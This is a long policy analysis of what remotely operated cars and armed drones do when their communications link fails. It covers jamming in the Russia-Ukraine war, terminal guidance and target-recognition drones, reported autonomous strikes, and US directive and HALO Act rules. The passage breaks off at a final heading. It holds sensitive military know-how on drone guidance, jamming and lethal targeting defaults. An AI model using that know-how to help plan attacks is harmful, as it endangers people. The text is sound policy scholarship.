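Germany has allowed remotely driven cars on public roads since December 2025, under the ordinance StVFernLV. Each vehicle needs approval for a defined area of operation. According to Brettin and colleagues, the definition must include network coverage, weather, time of day and traffic as well as geography. The vehicle must also be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the ordinance does not specify in detail how this should work. It is therefore unclear whether the approving authorities will accept simple braking in the lane.

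German law is more explicit about self-driving cars. A car must put itself into a minimal risk state when it has a relevant fault or reaches a system limit or the edge of its approved conditions. Brettin and colleagues find it unclear how this fits with remote assistance, because a car that requests help has arguably already reached one of those limits. On a strict reading of the law, the car should stop before it requests help.

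The UK has less specific law on remote driving. The Law Commission of England and Wales found in 2023 that no law expressly banned it, and recommended that drivers need permission to operate a vehicle from beyond the line of sight when nobody inside can take over. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers vehicles that drive themselves, so it does not apply to a car that a person steers remotely for the whole journey.

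BSI Flex 1886, published by the British Standards Institution in 2023, is the most detailed British text on link loss, but it is guidance and not law. It calls for vehicles to have enough onboard self-driving ability to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when the link degrades or fails, even if they are not meant to drive themselves continuously. It describes stopping in a straight line as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios" and better alternatives as a matter for research. A company that followed the guidance would have to put a small self-driving system into every remotely driven car and develop much of that system itself.

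## Drones in Ukraine that continue an attack without a link

Jamming constantly breaks the links between drones and their operators in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Under British guidance, a remotely driven car should bring itself to a safe stop when its link fails, but an attack drone that stops has failed in its task. Since about 2024, both armies have turned to drones that can finish an attack without a link, or that use a cable, which can't be jammed. A person still chooses the target for most of these drones, but some recent ones may leave that choice to software.

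### Why the last seconds go wrong

Most small attack drones in this war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies using video from the drone's own camera. The pilot needs a clear picture and working controls until impact, but the link is often weakest near the target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres. A pilot may therefore fly for kilometres and then lose control just short of the target.

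Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses its link 250 metres from a lorry. It needs another 12.5 seconds to reach the lorry's position. A lorry driving at 30 kilometres an hour moves about 100 metres in that time, so a drone that only holds its last course will probably miss. Even if the lorry is parked, an aiming error of two degrees would make the drone miss by almost nine metres.

Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. According to CSIS, pilots may face delays of two to three seconds, which makes a moving target very hard to hit by hand. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said the country's own jammers also frequently interfered with its drones.

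Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, served with a Ukrainian FPV team from late 2024 to early 2025. He arrived excited to work with a cutting-edge weapon and left "a bit disillusioned", partly because jamming stopped so many attacks (Axe, 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*).

### Four responses to jamming

#### Optical fibre

The pilot of a drone connected by optical fibre keeps video and control despite radio jamming. The pilot finds and chooses the target, steers the drone all the way to it, and can turn away until the drone is too close to miss. If the fibre breaks, the pilot loses both video and control at once.

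*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute IFRI, dates the arrival of fibre drones to 2024. Its claim that these drones made the race between drones and jammers obsolete is too strong for the war as a whole, since Jajcay's team was still losing drones to jamming the following winter.

#### Terminal guidance

With terminal guidance, the pilot finds and marks a target, which counts as selecting it under US policy. The drone then steers itself to the target, even if it loses its link to the pilot.

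The pilot can dependably abort an attack only before marking the target. On one widely used Ukrainian system that CSIS describes, the pilot can make only small corrections after that, even if the link still works. Other systems may let the pilot cancel after marking the target, but only until jamming cuts the link.

Better software lengthens the time a drone flies by itself after locking on to a target. CSIS reports that drones could once recognise a target from about 300 metres, but that the average in combat had risen to about a kilometre, with up to two kilometres in good conditions. At 20 metres per second, a drone that locks on at 300 metres flies by itself for 15 seconds, compared with 50 seconds from one kilometre and 100 seconds from two. The longer distance lets the pilot mark the target before the drone reaches the jammer, but it also gives a civilian more time to walk into view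 after the pilot can no longer respond.

#### Onboard navigation

Jamming can also block satellite positioning, so some drones find their position by comparing the ground below with stored images. People still choose the destination and usually the route. If a pilot takes over again near the target, the pilot can still abort the attack at that point. Otherwise, the last chance to abort is before the link fails, or before launch if the drone never had a link.

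The Lyutyi is a Ukrainian drone reportedly behind up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. One of its operators told CSIS about mission plans of 15 to 20 pages that cover the flight minute by minute. The drone can fly parts of its route alone, but an operator mostly steers the final approach by hand, even when the target is more than 1,250 kilometres away. Ukrainian officials would not explain how the link works at that distance.

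#### Automatic target recognition

Recognition software searches the camera image for objects that resemble those in its training data. If it only outlines them, the operator still chooses the target and can abort until the same point as with terminal guidance. If the software is also allowed to mark a target without confirmation, the operator decides only where to send the drone and what kinds of object it may attack, and nobody can reject a bad choice once the link fails.

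Recognising an object's type does not establish that it is a lawful target. CSIS describes a Ukrainian product that can identify infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Civilian vans may become lawful targets if an army uses them for supplies, but from the air a van carrying soldiers can look the same as one carrying civilians.

| Response | What the person decides | Last chance to abort |
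|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre | Target and steering | Just before impact |
| Terminal guidance | Target | Marking; later on systems that can cancel while the link works |
| Onboard navigation | Destination, and the target if a pilot takes over on arrival | When the last working link fails, or at launch if there is none |
| Recognition, operator confirms | Target, from those the software outlines | As with terminal guidance |
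| Recognition, software chooses | Area and types of target | When the link fails, or at launch if there is none |

### One attack from launch to impact

In a typical short-range attack with terminal guidance, the drone might fly at 20 metres per second, with the pilot marking a lorry from a kilometre away and a jammer cutting the link for the last 250 metres. These figures are illustrative.

| Seconds before impact | What happens | Who does it | Who could stop the attack |
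|---|---|---|---|
| Several minutes | The crew launches the drone and flies it to the area | Pilot | Pilot |
| 60 | A lorry appears on the screen, and someone checks whether it is military | Pilot, perhaps with recognition software | Pilot |
| 50 | The lorry becomes the target | Pilot | Pilot |
| 50 to 12.5 | The drone steers towards it | Drone, while the pilot watches | Pilot, if the system can cancel |
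| 12.5 | The link drops | Jammer | Nobody |
| 12.5 to 0 | The drone follows the lorry and hits it | Drone, while nobody watches | Nobody |

The pilot can cancel the attack only if a problem appears at least 6.4 seconds before the link drops. With the delays from the earlier example of an armed drone, the pilot needs that long to see the problem, decide and get a command to the aircraft. If a bus pulls up beside the lorry less than about 19 seconds before impact, the command to cancel will arrive after the jammer has cut the link.

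If the link drops before the pilot has marked a target, a drone with only terminal guidance has nothing to attack. It may crash or fly on until the pilot regains control. CSIS describes a function that holds the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area so that the pilot can resume the search on the other side. A drone that is allowed to choose its own target could still attack without the link.

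Accounts differ on this point for Ukraine's newer medium-range drones, which attack supply vehicles, depots and command posts up to about 200 kilometres behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* relays a description from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in which an operator flies the drone to a chosen area of the map and onboard systems then take over navigation and targeting. The software recognises military equipment, marks a target and steers the drone into its final dive. The description includes no step in which an operator approves the target.

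In *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, who have all worked on defence policy at the Pentagon, write that a human still chooses the target for the TFL-1, another Ukrainian system, before it continues alone. Viktor Taran, the head of a Ukrainian school for drone pilots, is less clear about whether a person chooses the target for the Hornet, an American medium-range drone that Ukraine uses heavily. He wrote in Ukrainian Week that if jamming cuts the link in the final stage, the Hornet can still "identify and hit its target on its own".

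"Its target" could mean a lorry that an operator has already marked, which the Hornet only needs to find again, or any lorry the software finds, in which case the drone itself selects which one to attack.

### Hit rates

The best-known figures on effectiveness come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation, including guidance onto a target the operator has confirmed, raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures.

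CSIS summarises this as making strikes "three to four times more likely to succeed". That fits only the upper end of the starting range, since a rise from 20% to 80% is fourfold but a rise from 10% to 70% is sevenfold. The gain would be smaller for highly skilled FPV pilots, whose success rate CSIS puts at 30–50%. The same guidance would multiply their success rate by about 1.4 to 2.7.

If attempts are independent, the average number of drones needed for one success is 1 divided by the success rate, which is about seven drones at 15% and between one and two at 75%. CSIS's interviewees gave similar numbers, saying that one or two drones could achieve what otherwise takes eight or nine. The figures are consistent, but they all came from the same group of people.

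It is also unclear whether each rate is measured from launch or from the moment the pilot marks a target. If a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 before the pilots can mark a target, and hits with 45 of the other 60, its success rate is 75% from marking but only 45% from launch. If the 70–80% figure starts at marking and the 10–20% figure starts at launch, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of guidance. Better units may also have received the new drones first.

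The definition of a "hit" is also fairly generous. Operators told CSIS that the drone would probably strike the tank or trench, but not necessarily its most vulnerable part. Some of the estimates came from companies that sell guidance systems, and the armed forces want foreign governments to pay for more of these systems. A large improvement is still plausible, because guidance covers the seconds when pilots most often lose control. Measuring the improvement exactly would require records of every launch, including the failures.

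### How widely the drones are used

Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, according to CSIS. That was equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. CSIS concluded that fully autonomous weapons were not yet on the battlefield, because software performed parts of an attack but rarely searched for, chose and struck a target by itself.

Kostiuk and colleagues reached a similar view in February 2026. They wrote that software mostly helped guide drones, track targets and handle data while people kept control of lethal decisions, based on public sources and interviews with soldiers, companies and officials. NATO's Allied Command Transformation supported the study, and one of the researchers has worked for a Ukrainian association of arms manufacturers. They also recommend closer ties between NATO and Ukraine's arms industry. Given these interests,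 they would have little reason to play down what Ukrainian drones can do, which makes their caution about autonomy more credible.

According to Axe, a journalist who covers the war, AI targeting became widespread on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on medium-range drones in 2026. Axe puts Ukraine's annual production at millions of FPV drones and tens of thousands of medium-range ones, but these totals do not show how many have guidance that works without a link. An attack without infantry can still depend entirely on remote control. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS calls this the first fully unmanned operation, but people operated all the machines remotely.

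The most specific public number for medium-range drones is a count of 130 "analyst-assessed" strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, published in *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) by RSIS, a research school in Singapore. RSIS does not name the analysts, but the Kyiv Independent attributes the same number to Tochnyi, a group that works out where published videos were filmed. Tochnyi found 55 such strikes in April.

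This method gives a minimum number of successful attacks. Units choose which videos to release and have little reason to publish misses, so the count cannot be used to calculate a hit rate. An analyst at a Kyiv research centre told the Kyiv Independent that the real toll was probably much higher. Part of the increase from April to May could be due to units publishing more of their footage.

The videos are also poor evidence of autonomy. If footage from a drone's own camera runs until impact, at least its video link was still working. A drone that finished its attack without transmitting anything would leave no video of the impact unless another drone filmed it.

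The effect of these strikes on the war is more disputed. RSIS credits them with tilting it in Ukraine's favour and notes that in May Russia recorded its first net monthly loss of territory in Ukraine in years. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Enemy logistics in Luhansk Oblast and on routes to Crimea* also describes a successful campaign, and adds that allied support "could be decisive". The blog Events in Ukraine cites a generally pro-Ukrainian analyst who estimated that drones hit at most 1–5% of vehicles on key roads. Strikes at that rate could still delay supplies if drivers avoid the roads or travel only at night, but they fall far short of a blockade.

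### Russian drones and the loss of Starlink

Russia's long-range Shahed drones originally flew without an operator to fixed coordinates that their crews entered before launch. People chose the target, but nobody could call off the attack after take-off. Some later versions carry a camera and a data link, which let an operator steer them towards the end of the flight. The link gave people more control, but it also gave Ukraine a signal to jam.

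The smaller V2U, by contrast, appears to be autonomous, according to Ukrainian intelligence. Russia began using it shortly before CSIS reported that autonomous weapons had not reached the battlefield. Ukraine based its description on an examination of captured drones, which can show what the software was able to do but not what Russian crews allowed it to do in a particular attack.

Satellite internet links are harder to block with ground-based jammers. Russian forces used Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX, for communications and on some attack drones, although SpaceX did not sell it to them. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government limited service in Ukraine to registered terminals, which cut off the ones Russia was using.

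The block showed that a drone's link can depend on a company as well as on radio conditions. A jammer affects one area, but a provider can disconnect every unregistered terminal in a country. Pilots lost control of drones that needed Starlink for steering, while drones that could navigate and attack by themselves were unaffected.

The block's effect on Russian operations is harder to measure. Horowitz and colleagues report that Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days that February and attribute this largely to its expanded use of drones. Russian units were losing Starlink at about the same time, so we can't tell from the gains alone how much each contributed. A better test would compare Russian drone attacks with and without Starlink before and after the block.

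Ukraine depends on the same company. The Azov corps of its National Guard helped fit Starlink to the Hornet to extend the drone's range and help it resist jamming, according to Ukrainian Week. Kostiuk and colleagues list reliance on a single satellite provider among Ukraine's main weaknesses and recommend combining several kinds of link. Letting drones do more by themselves also reduces the dependence, and the loss of Starlink may have given Russia an extra reason to do that.

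### The Zaporizhzhia attack of July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small winged attack drone, killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. In August *The New York Times* reported that Ukrainian investigators believed the drone had chosen its final target itself. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, sets out their evidence in its summary of the report, *NYT* (2026).

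The Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found small computers inside such drones that can run AI, with images of the terrain stored on them. Russia had not encrypted the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, so Ukrainian experts could examine its code. They said the code showed what kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

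The investigators think a person programmed the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it looked for something such as a propane tank. If so, nobody could abort the attack after launch.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering. They don't show that the drone chose its target, because a drone could also fly to stored coordinates without a link. Whether it chose the target depends on its code, which the public knows only from the Ukrainian officials' description. *The New York Times* saw and photographed the remains of two other drones, but its article did not show the one that killed the three civilians.

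Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the newspaper that the computers were the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI (Tu.no, *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, 2026). Her claim is narrower than saying software chose the target on 6 July. The computers' manufacturer pointed out that they have many uses.

It is also uncertain what the drone selected. If its crew chose a particular petrol station, the software may only have chosen where on the site to strike, much as some guided missiles pick a point on a ship. If the crew gave it a district and it could attack any propane tank there, the software chose the target. Tu.no adds that the drone was trying to reach the station when it crashed into a wall. The software was therefore probably not aiming at the three people, even if it was working as the investigators believe.

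Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writes that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Early Shaheds had already killed many people with nobody controlling them in flight, so the claim makes sense only if "the loop" means the choice of the final target. That choice is the part of the case with the least public evidence.

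### The reported trial near Chasiv Yar

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that Ukraine carried out such an attack two years earlier. He told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions with no connection to an operator and orders to attack whatever they found. The Oxford Internet Institute's notice of the article, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026), shows that the magazine's headline presented soldiers' deaths as fact.

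Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the trial near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. When their crews switched them to a "Terminator mode", the drones reportedly cut their own link, then searched for targets with onboard software.

Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that the drone itself would almost certainly have made the final choice of target. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one lorry.

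The report still rests on Kokhanovskyy's account. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and in August UNITED24 Media, a government-linked outlet, called it the only evidence for the deaths. Kokhanovskyy develops drones and could benefit from a reputation for advanced technology. But the account describes conduct that Ukraine's current rules forbid, and a developer who depends on government orders might prefer not to disclose that.

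Footage from the inspection flights, if published, could support part of the story. It might show two dead soldiers and a damaged lorry, but other drones or artillery could have hit them in such a heavily contested area. To establish that the ten drones did it, an investigator would need to know where each one went and what was there beforehand. A drone that sends nothing back and destroys itself leaves few records of either. Small Wars Journal warns that this makes violations of the law harder to prove and easier to deny.

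The trial fits poorly with CSIS's finding, published the following year, that autonomous weapons were absent from the battlefield. CSIS's interviewees may not have known about the trial or may not have wanted to discuss it. A single secret test could also have taken place without changing how ordinary units fought. These possibilities mean that CSIS's finding does not refute the story, though they do not make it more likely to be true.

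If the account is accurate, the drones' software only had to find people or vehicles, which is easier than telling a tank from a tractor. Before launch, the crew would have had to be sure that everyone in the area was a lawful target, and that nobody would wander in, surrender or be too badly wounded to fight before the drones arrived.

### Ukraine's rules and their critics

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage, according to UNITED24 Media. Small Wars Journal instead describes the rule as a ban on using AI during the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, that ban would forbid the terminal guidance systems that Ukraine buys in large numbers, so UNITED24 Media's version is more plausible.

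The rule is hard to apply because Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS found that people there often use "autonomous" for any uncrewed machine, or for one that can navigate by itself. In the ministry's account of its medium-range drones, the difficulty is what counts as verification. The drones comply if an operator verifies each vehicle after the software marks it. But if sending a drone to an area known to contain Russian lorries counts as verification, the rule permits much of what it appears to ban.

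Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza reported in August that nobody had linked any deaths to the tests. *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in July, and that in September Fedorov launched Army of Robots, a venture to replace people on the battlefield. He therefore has a commercial interest in the technology, but he was also in a position to know about the tests.

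Ukrainian officers and manufacturers defend greater autonomy mainly by pointing out that Ukraine has fewer soldiers to lose than Russia. They told CSIS that they wanted machines to take over direct combat, with people still deciding whether to attack. Some companies plan to go further. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer, hopes its customers will eventually need only to launch a drone and give it a location on the map.

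McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that these incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. The spread of terminal guidance partly supports this concern. Once a drone can recognise a lorry and steer to it, the operator's approval may be the only step that still needs a link, and jamming gives commanders a reason to drop that step.

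Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that human approval is much of a safeguard, even where it remains. He told UNITED24 Media that relying on a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the software's speed and authority. Short training may add to the problem. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. That may be enough to learn the controls, since the drone does the difficult flying, but guidance software does not make it easier to judge whether a van is carrying soldiers.

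Hoskins expects any country fighting for its existence to use whatever means it has, and does not conclude that Ukraine should give up these weapons. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the same outlet that the rules need to be clearer. For Ukraine, that would include settling whether an operator must verify the particular vehicle, and whether a drone may attack if it loses its link before the operator has done so.

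## What a weapon should do when its link is lost

Ukraine's rules leave it unclear whether a drone may attack if its link fails before an operator has verified the target. US policy had an explicit rule on this from 2012 until January 2023, when the Department of Defense removed it. A Senate bill would bring it back in a broader form.

### The rule in the 2012 directive

The Department of Defense's 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon did not select and engage any target or target group that an authorised operator had not already selected. The department's May 2017 amendment made only administrative changes and kept this requirement.

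The rule did not require a weapon to abort when its link failed. If an operator had already marked a lorry, a drone could still strike it but could not pick another one to strike. The rule applied only to selecting a target and then engaging it, so the drone could also track other vehicles and show them to the operator once the link returned.

The sentence adds a requirement to the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. The definition covers any weapon intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, whereas the sentence required a design that achieved that result. If faulty software made a jammed drone attack the nearest similar vehicle, the drone might still fit the definition, but its design would not have met the requirement.

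The rule allowed exceptions. It was one of the conditions for ordinary approval, and a weapon intended for use outside those conditions needed approval from three senior officials. They could in principle have approved a drone that chose its own targets when jammed.

### What replaced it in 2023

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive has no such sentence, but two of its provisions partly serve the same purpose. One is a general requirement that a weapon end an engagement, or get more input from the operator, if it cannot complete the engagement within limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions. The 2012 version mentioned only a time limit, and the 2023 version adds geographic area and other constraints.

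Without a link, the weapon cannot get more input, so it must end any engagement that would exceed its limits. But losing the link does not in itself exceed a limit. If a drone loses its link ten minutes into a permitted hour and is still inside its permitted area, this duty does not stop it from attacking, unless its commander has required a working link.

The other provision is senior review. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the new wording makes clear that a weapon with an autonomous mode needs review. A drone designed to choose its own targets once jammed has such a mode, so it would generally need senior approval under either the 2012 or the 2023 version. The 2023 directive is weaker on a drone that chooses its own targets by accident, because only the general requirements on testing and failures apply. Scharre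 notes that testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as it should, whereas the 2012 text used the stronger word "ensure".

Outsiders also know little about how senior review works in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. Asked again in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons.

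A separate change in 2023 made link loss more important. The 2012 directive exempted some supervised defensive weapons from senior review, but only if they defended crewed bases or vehicles. Scharre points out that this kept people close enough to shut the weapon down by hand. The 2023 exemption also covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. If a gun on an uncrewed boat loses its link, nobody is aboard to switch it off, and the 2023 directive does not specify whether it may keep choosing targets. The old lost-link rule covered only semi-autonomous weapons, so it would not have applied to this gun either, but the gun would have needed senior approval.

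### No public reason for the deletion

The Department of Defense does not appear to have explained publicly why it removed the sentence. Its announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, gives only general reasons for the revision, such as advances in technology and a requirement to update directives periodically. Garamone's official article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, describes the core of the policy as unchanged. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

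An official explained two smaller edits at a briefing, saying the department had removed the word "control" in places because people kept asking how it differed from "judgment", and had replaced "shall" with "will" to follow its style guide. Human Rights Watch reports both explanations but none for deleting the lost-link sentence. Scharre's notes on the most significant changes do not mention the deletion.

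The drafters may have considered the deleted sentence unnecessary once the directive required review of weapons with an autonomous mode. That would fit Horowitz's description of the revision as "clarifications and refinements", quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Or they may have wanted to make it easier to build weapons that keep fighting when jammed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives the disruption of remotely piloted weapons in Ukraine as one reason for updating the directive, but does not connect it to the deletion. The first explanation seems likelier, because senior officials could already approve weapons that keep fighting when jammed under the old text. The revision that the president ordered in June 2026 might show which explanation is right, but no new version had appeared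 by early December.

### What the HALO Act would restore

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or HALO Act, on 8 June 2026, three days after the president's order. The bill would write much of the directive into law in a stricter form. Section 3(f) would restore the lost-link rule and extend it to autonomous weapons. It would also apply to any weapon that "is, or is part of, an unmanned platform", which includes a loitering munition.

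Under this rule, an autonomous weapon could choose its own targets only while its link worked. That makes sense for a weapon whose operator is meant to supervise it, but it would defeat the purpose of a weapon built to fight without communications. The rule could also leave the uncrewed boat undefended. The bill exempts defensive weapons like the boat's gun from senior review, but section 3(f) has no exception for them. If an enemy jammed the boat and then fired missiles at it, the gun would not be allowed to choose which missiles to shoot down.

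The rule also applies when communications are "degraded", a term the bill does not define. The vagueness mattered less in 2012, because a semi-autonomous weapon was never supposed to choose its own targets. An autonomous weapon would need a precise threshold at which it must stop choosing targets.

The bill also has a gap, because an American weapon built without a link, like the Russian drones that Ukrainian investigators found without antennas, could not lose communications and so arguably would not be covered by section 3(f). Another part of the bill requires weapons that use AI in targeting to give operators information on their status in real time or close to it. A weapon without a link could hardly comply, but one that searched for radar signals without using AI might be subject to neither requirement. Congress could close the gap by applying section 3(f) whenever a weapon has no working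 link, even if it never had one.

The bill would also require senior review of more weapons. The 2023 directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon if it is not intended to have an autonomous mode, but the bill exempts it only if it has no "capability to function" as an autonomous weapon. The bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further communication with an operator. Read literally, that includes a drone that finishes an attack on a target its operator has already chosen.

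#### Whether an operator may preselect a whole class

The 2012 rule covered individual targets and specific target groups. Section 3(f) adds "general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator has not previously selected. An operator might select a model of tank before launch, and after the link fails, the drone might find a tank of that model that nobody has seen.

On a permissive reading, the drone may attack, because the operator selected the type. Mentioning types that an operator has not selected would make little sense if an operator could not select one. American courts also generally try to give every word of a law some effect, which favours this reading.

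On a strict reading, each item in the list is a separate prohibition. No operator selected this individual tank, so the drone may not attack it, regardless of what the operator decided about that model of tank. On this reading, the added words prohibit almost nothing new, because a weapon can attack a class only by attacking its members.

The rest of the bill mostly supports the strict reading. Like the directive's, its definition of a specific target group excludes general classes and specific types. The permissive reading would largely undo that exclusion. The bill also requires a commander's review before a weapon attacks "previously unauthorized targets". A defender of the permissive reading could reply that selecting a type authorises all its members, and that the bill elsewhere refers to "a designated set of potential targets".

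The added words therefore forbid little more than the 2012 rule did, but they give lawyers an argument for allowing much more. Congress could fix this by deleting them, or by stating that selecting a class or type does not count as selecting its members. If it wanted guns on uncrewed boats to keep working, it could add a narrow exception for defence against incoming missiles, which would be safer than leaving the rule ambiguous for every weapon.

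| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | HALO Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit lost-link rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weapons under that rule | Semi-autonomous, on uncrewed vehicles | None | Semi-autonomous and autonomous, on uncrewed vehicles |
| Finishing against a selected target | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Choosing a new target without a link | Needs senior approval, with exceptions | Needs senior approval, with exceptions | Forbidden, unless selecting a class is enough |
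| If the weapon cannot stay within its limits | End the attack or ask the operator | End the attack or ask the operator | End the attack until people have evaluated it |

### Four defaults in three situations

None of these texts requires a weapon to abort as soon as it loses its link. Designers can choose among four defaults:

- **Abort:** give up the attack and go to a place chosen beforehand.
- **Hold:** stay in the area without attacking and wait for the link to return.
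- **Finish:** attack the target that the operator has already selected.
- **Search:** look for a new target and attack it.

The consequences depend on what the weapon is attacking and what changes after the link drops.

| Default | Moving vehicle | Fixed radar | Civilians arrive after the link drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | The vehicle probably escapes | The radar survives, but a later attack may find it in the same place | The strike does not happen |
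| Hold | The drone may lose sight of the vehicle | The delay costs little unless the radar is in use or the drone runs out of power | The operator can see them if the link returns |
| Finish | The drone hits the right vehicle if it keeps it in view | The drone hits the right object | The strike may kill them |
| Search | The drone may hit a similar vehicle | The drone may hit a radar whose surroundings nobody has checked | They may be safe here, but the drone may strike near other people |

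If the target is a moving vehicle, the drone needs to keep it in view. If the drone loses sight of the vehicle while holding, it should not attack the first similar one it sees when it resumes, because that may well be a different vehicle.

Letting a weapon finish its attack after it loses its link is easier to justify when the target is fixed. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths even after losing the radio signal. A parked aircraft stays where the operator saw it, although a person may walk up to it after the link drops.

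If civilians arrive, the operator would probably have cancelled the attack, but a weapon that simply finishes cannot take them into account. How much this risk should count depends on how likely it is. Let V be the value of a successful strike and H the harm of a strike that the operator would have cancelled. Let A be the harm done by aborting, and p the chance that something happens after the link drops that would have made the operator cancel. Finishing has an expected value of (1 − p)V − pH, and aborting has a value of −A. Finishing is therefore better only if:

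**p < (V + A) ÷ (V + H)**

Suppose a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a successful one is good, and aborting does no harm. Finishing the strike is then better than aborting only if p, the probability that the strike would be wrongful, is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. In an empty area where events that would make the strike wrongful happen at random once every three hours on average, p reaches that limit after about nine minutes. In a busy town where they happen every ten minutes on average, it takes 29 seconds.

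These values are invented, and people will disagree about them. The formula also cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. But it shows why a single default for every target and place would be a poor choice.

### The argument for continuing

The case against an abort rule has four steps:

1. An enemy can often cut a weapon's link by jamming.
2. If the weapon aborts whenever this happens, a jammer can defeat it without destroying it.
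3. People have already decided to use force before the launch, so a weapon that continues is still carrying out a human decision.
4. The weapon should therefore continue.

The war in Ukraine amply supports the first step. The second is also true, but it supports letting a drone finish an attack on a selected target much more than letting it search for a new one. If jamming cut the link in 60 of 100 attacks, 45 of them after the operator had selected a target, an abort rule would lose all 60. A rule that let drones finish attacks on selected targets would lose only 15, saving three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise be lost.

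Permission to finish an attack on a target the operator has already selected helps less when jamming covers a wider area, because more links fail before the operator can select anything. Horowitz writes that the US military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. A drone there might lose its link hours before it reached any target, so permission to finish an attack would be of little use. This is a much stronger case for letting a weapon search for targets than short-range jamming around a single vehicle.

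Horowitz takes the third step by comparing such weapons with existing missiles. In one example, a commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches a missile, which then uses an AI-enabled seeker to find an aircraft. Nobody can override the missile after launch, but Horowitz notes that people make the same decisions before launching an ordinary radar-guided missile.

This works if the people who authorise the launch know roughly what the missile will meet. A pilot who fires at a nearby aircraft usually does, but a commander who sends a drone to search for hours may not. Horowitz accepts that the surroundings matter, and finds it easier to imagine autonomous weapons that reliably attack ships or aircraft than ones that judge whether a person is a combatant. Horowitz also thinks an autonomous tank would probably need a lot of human oversight. So the third step supports searching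 in some places but not as a general default, since even at sea, ferries and fishing boats may share the area with warships.

The enemy can also exploit a weapon that keeps searching after it loses its link, by jamming the link and then setting out decoys that an operator would have recognised. This may let the enemy redirect the attack, whereas jamming a weapon that is set to abort only stops the attack. The enemy has less opportunity to do either when a drone is finishing an attack on a target it has kept in view.

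The 2023 directive's definition of failure leaves room for a weapon to continue after losing its link. It lists jamming among the causes of failure, as the 2012 version did, but adds that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets". Scharre takes this to mean that the department does not expect zero failures. Human Rights Watch objects that never engaging may be the right policy for weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people.

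### The argument for aborting

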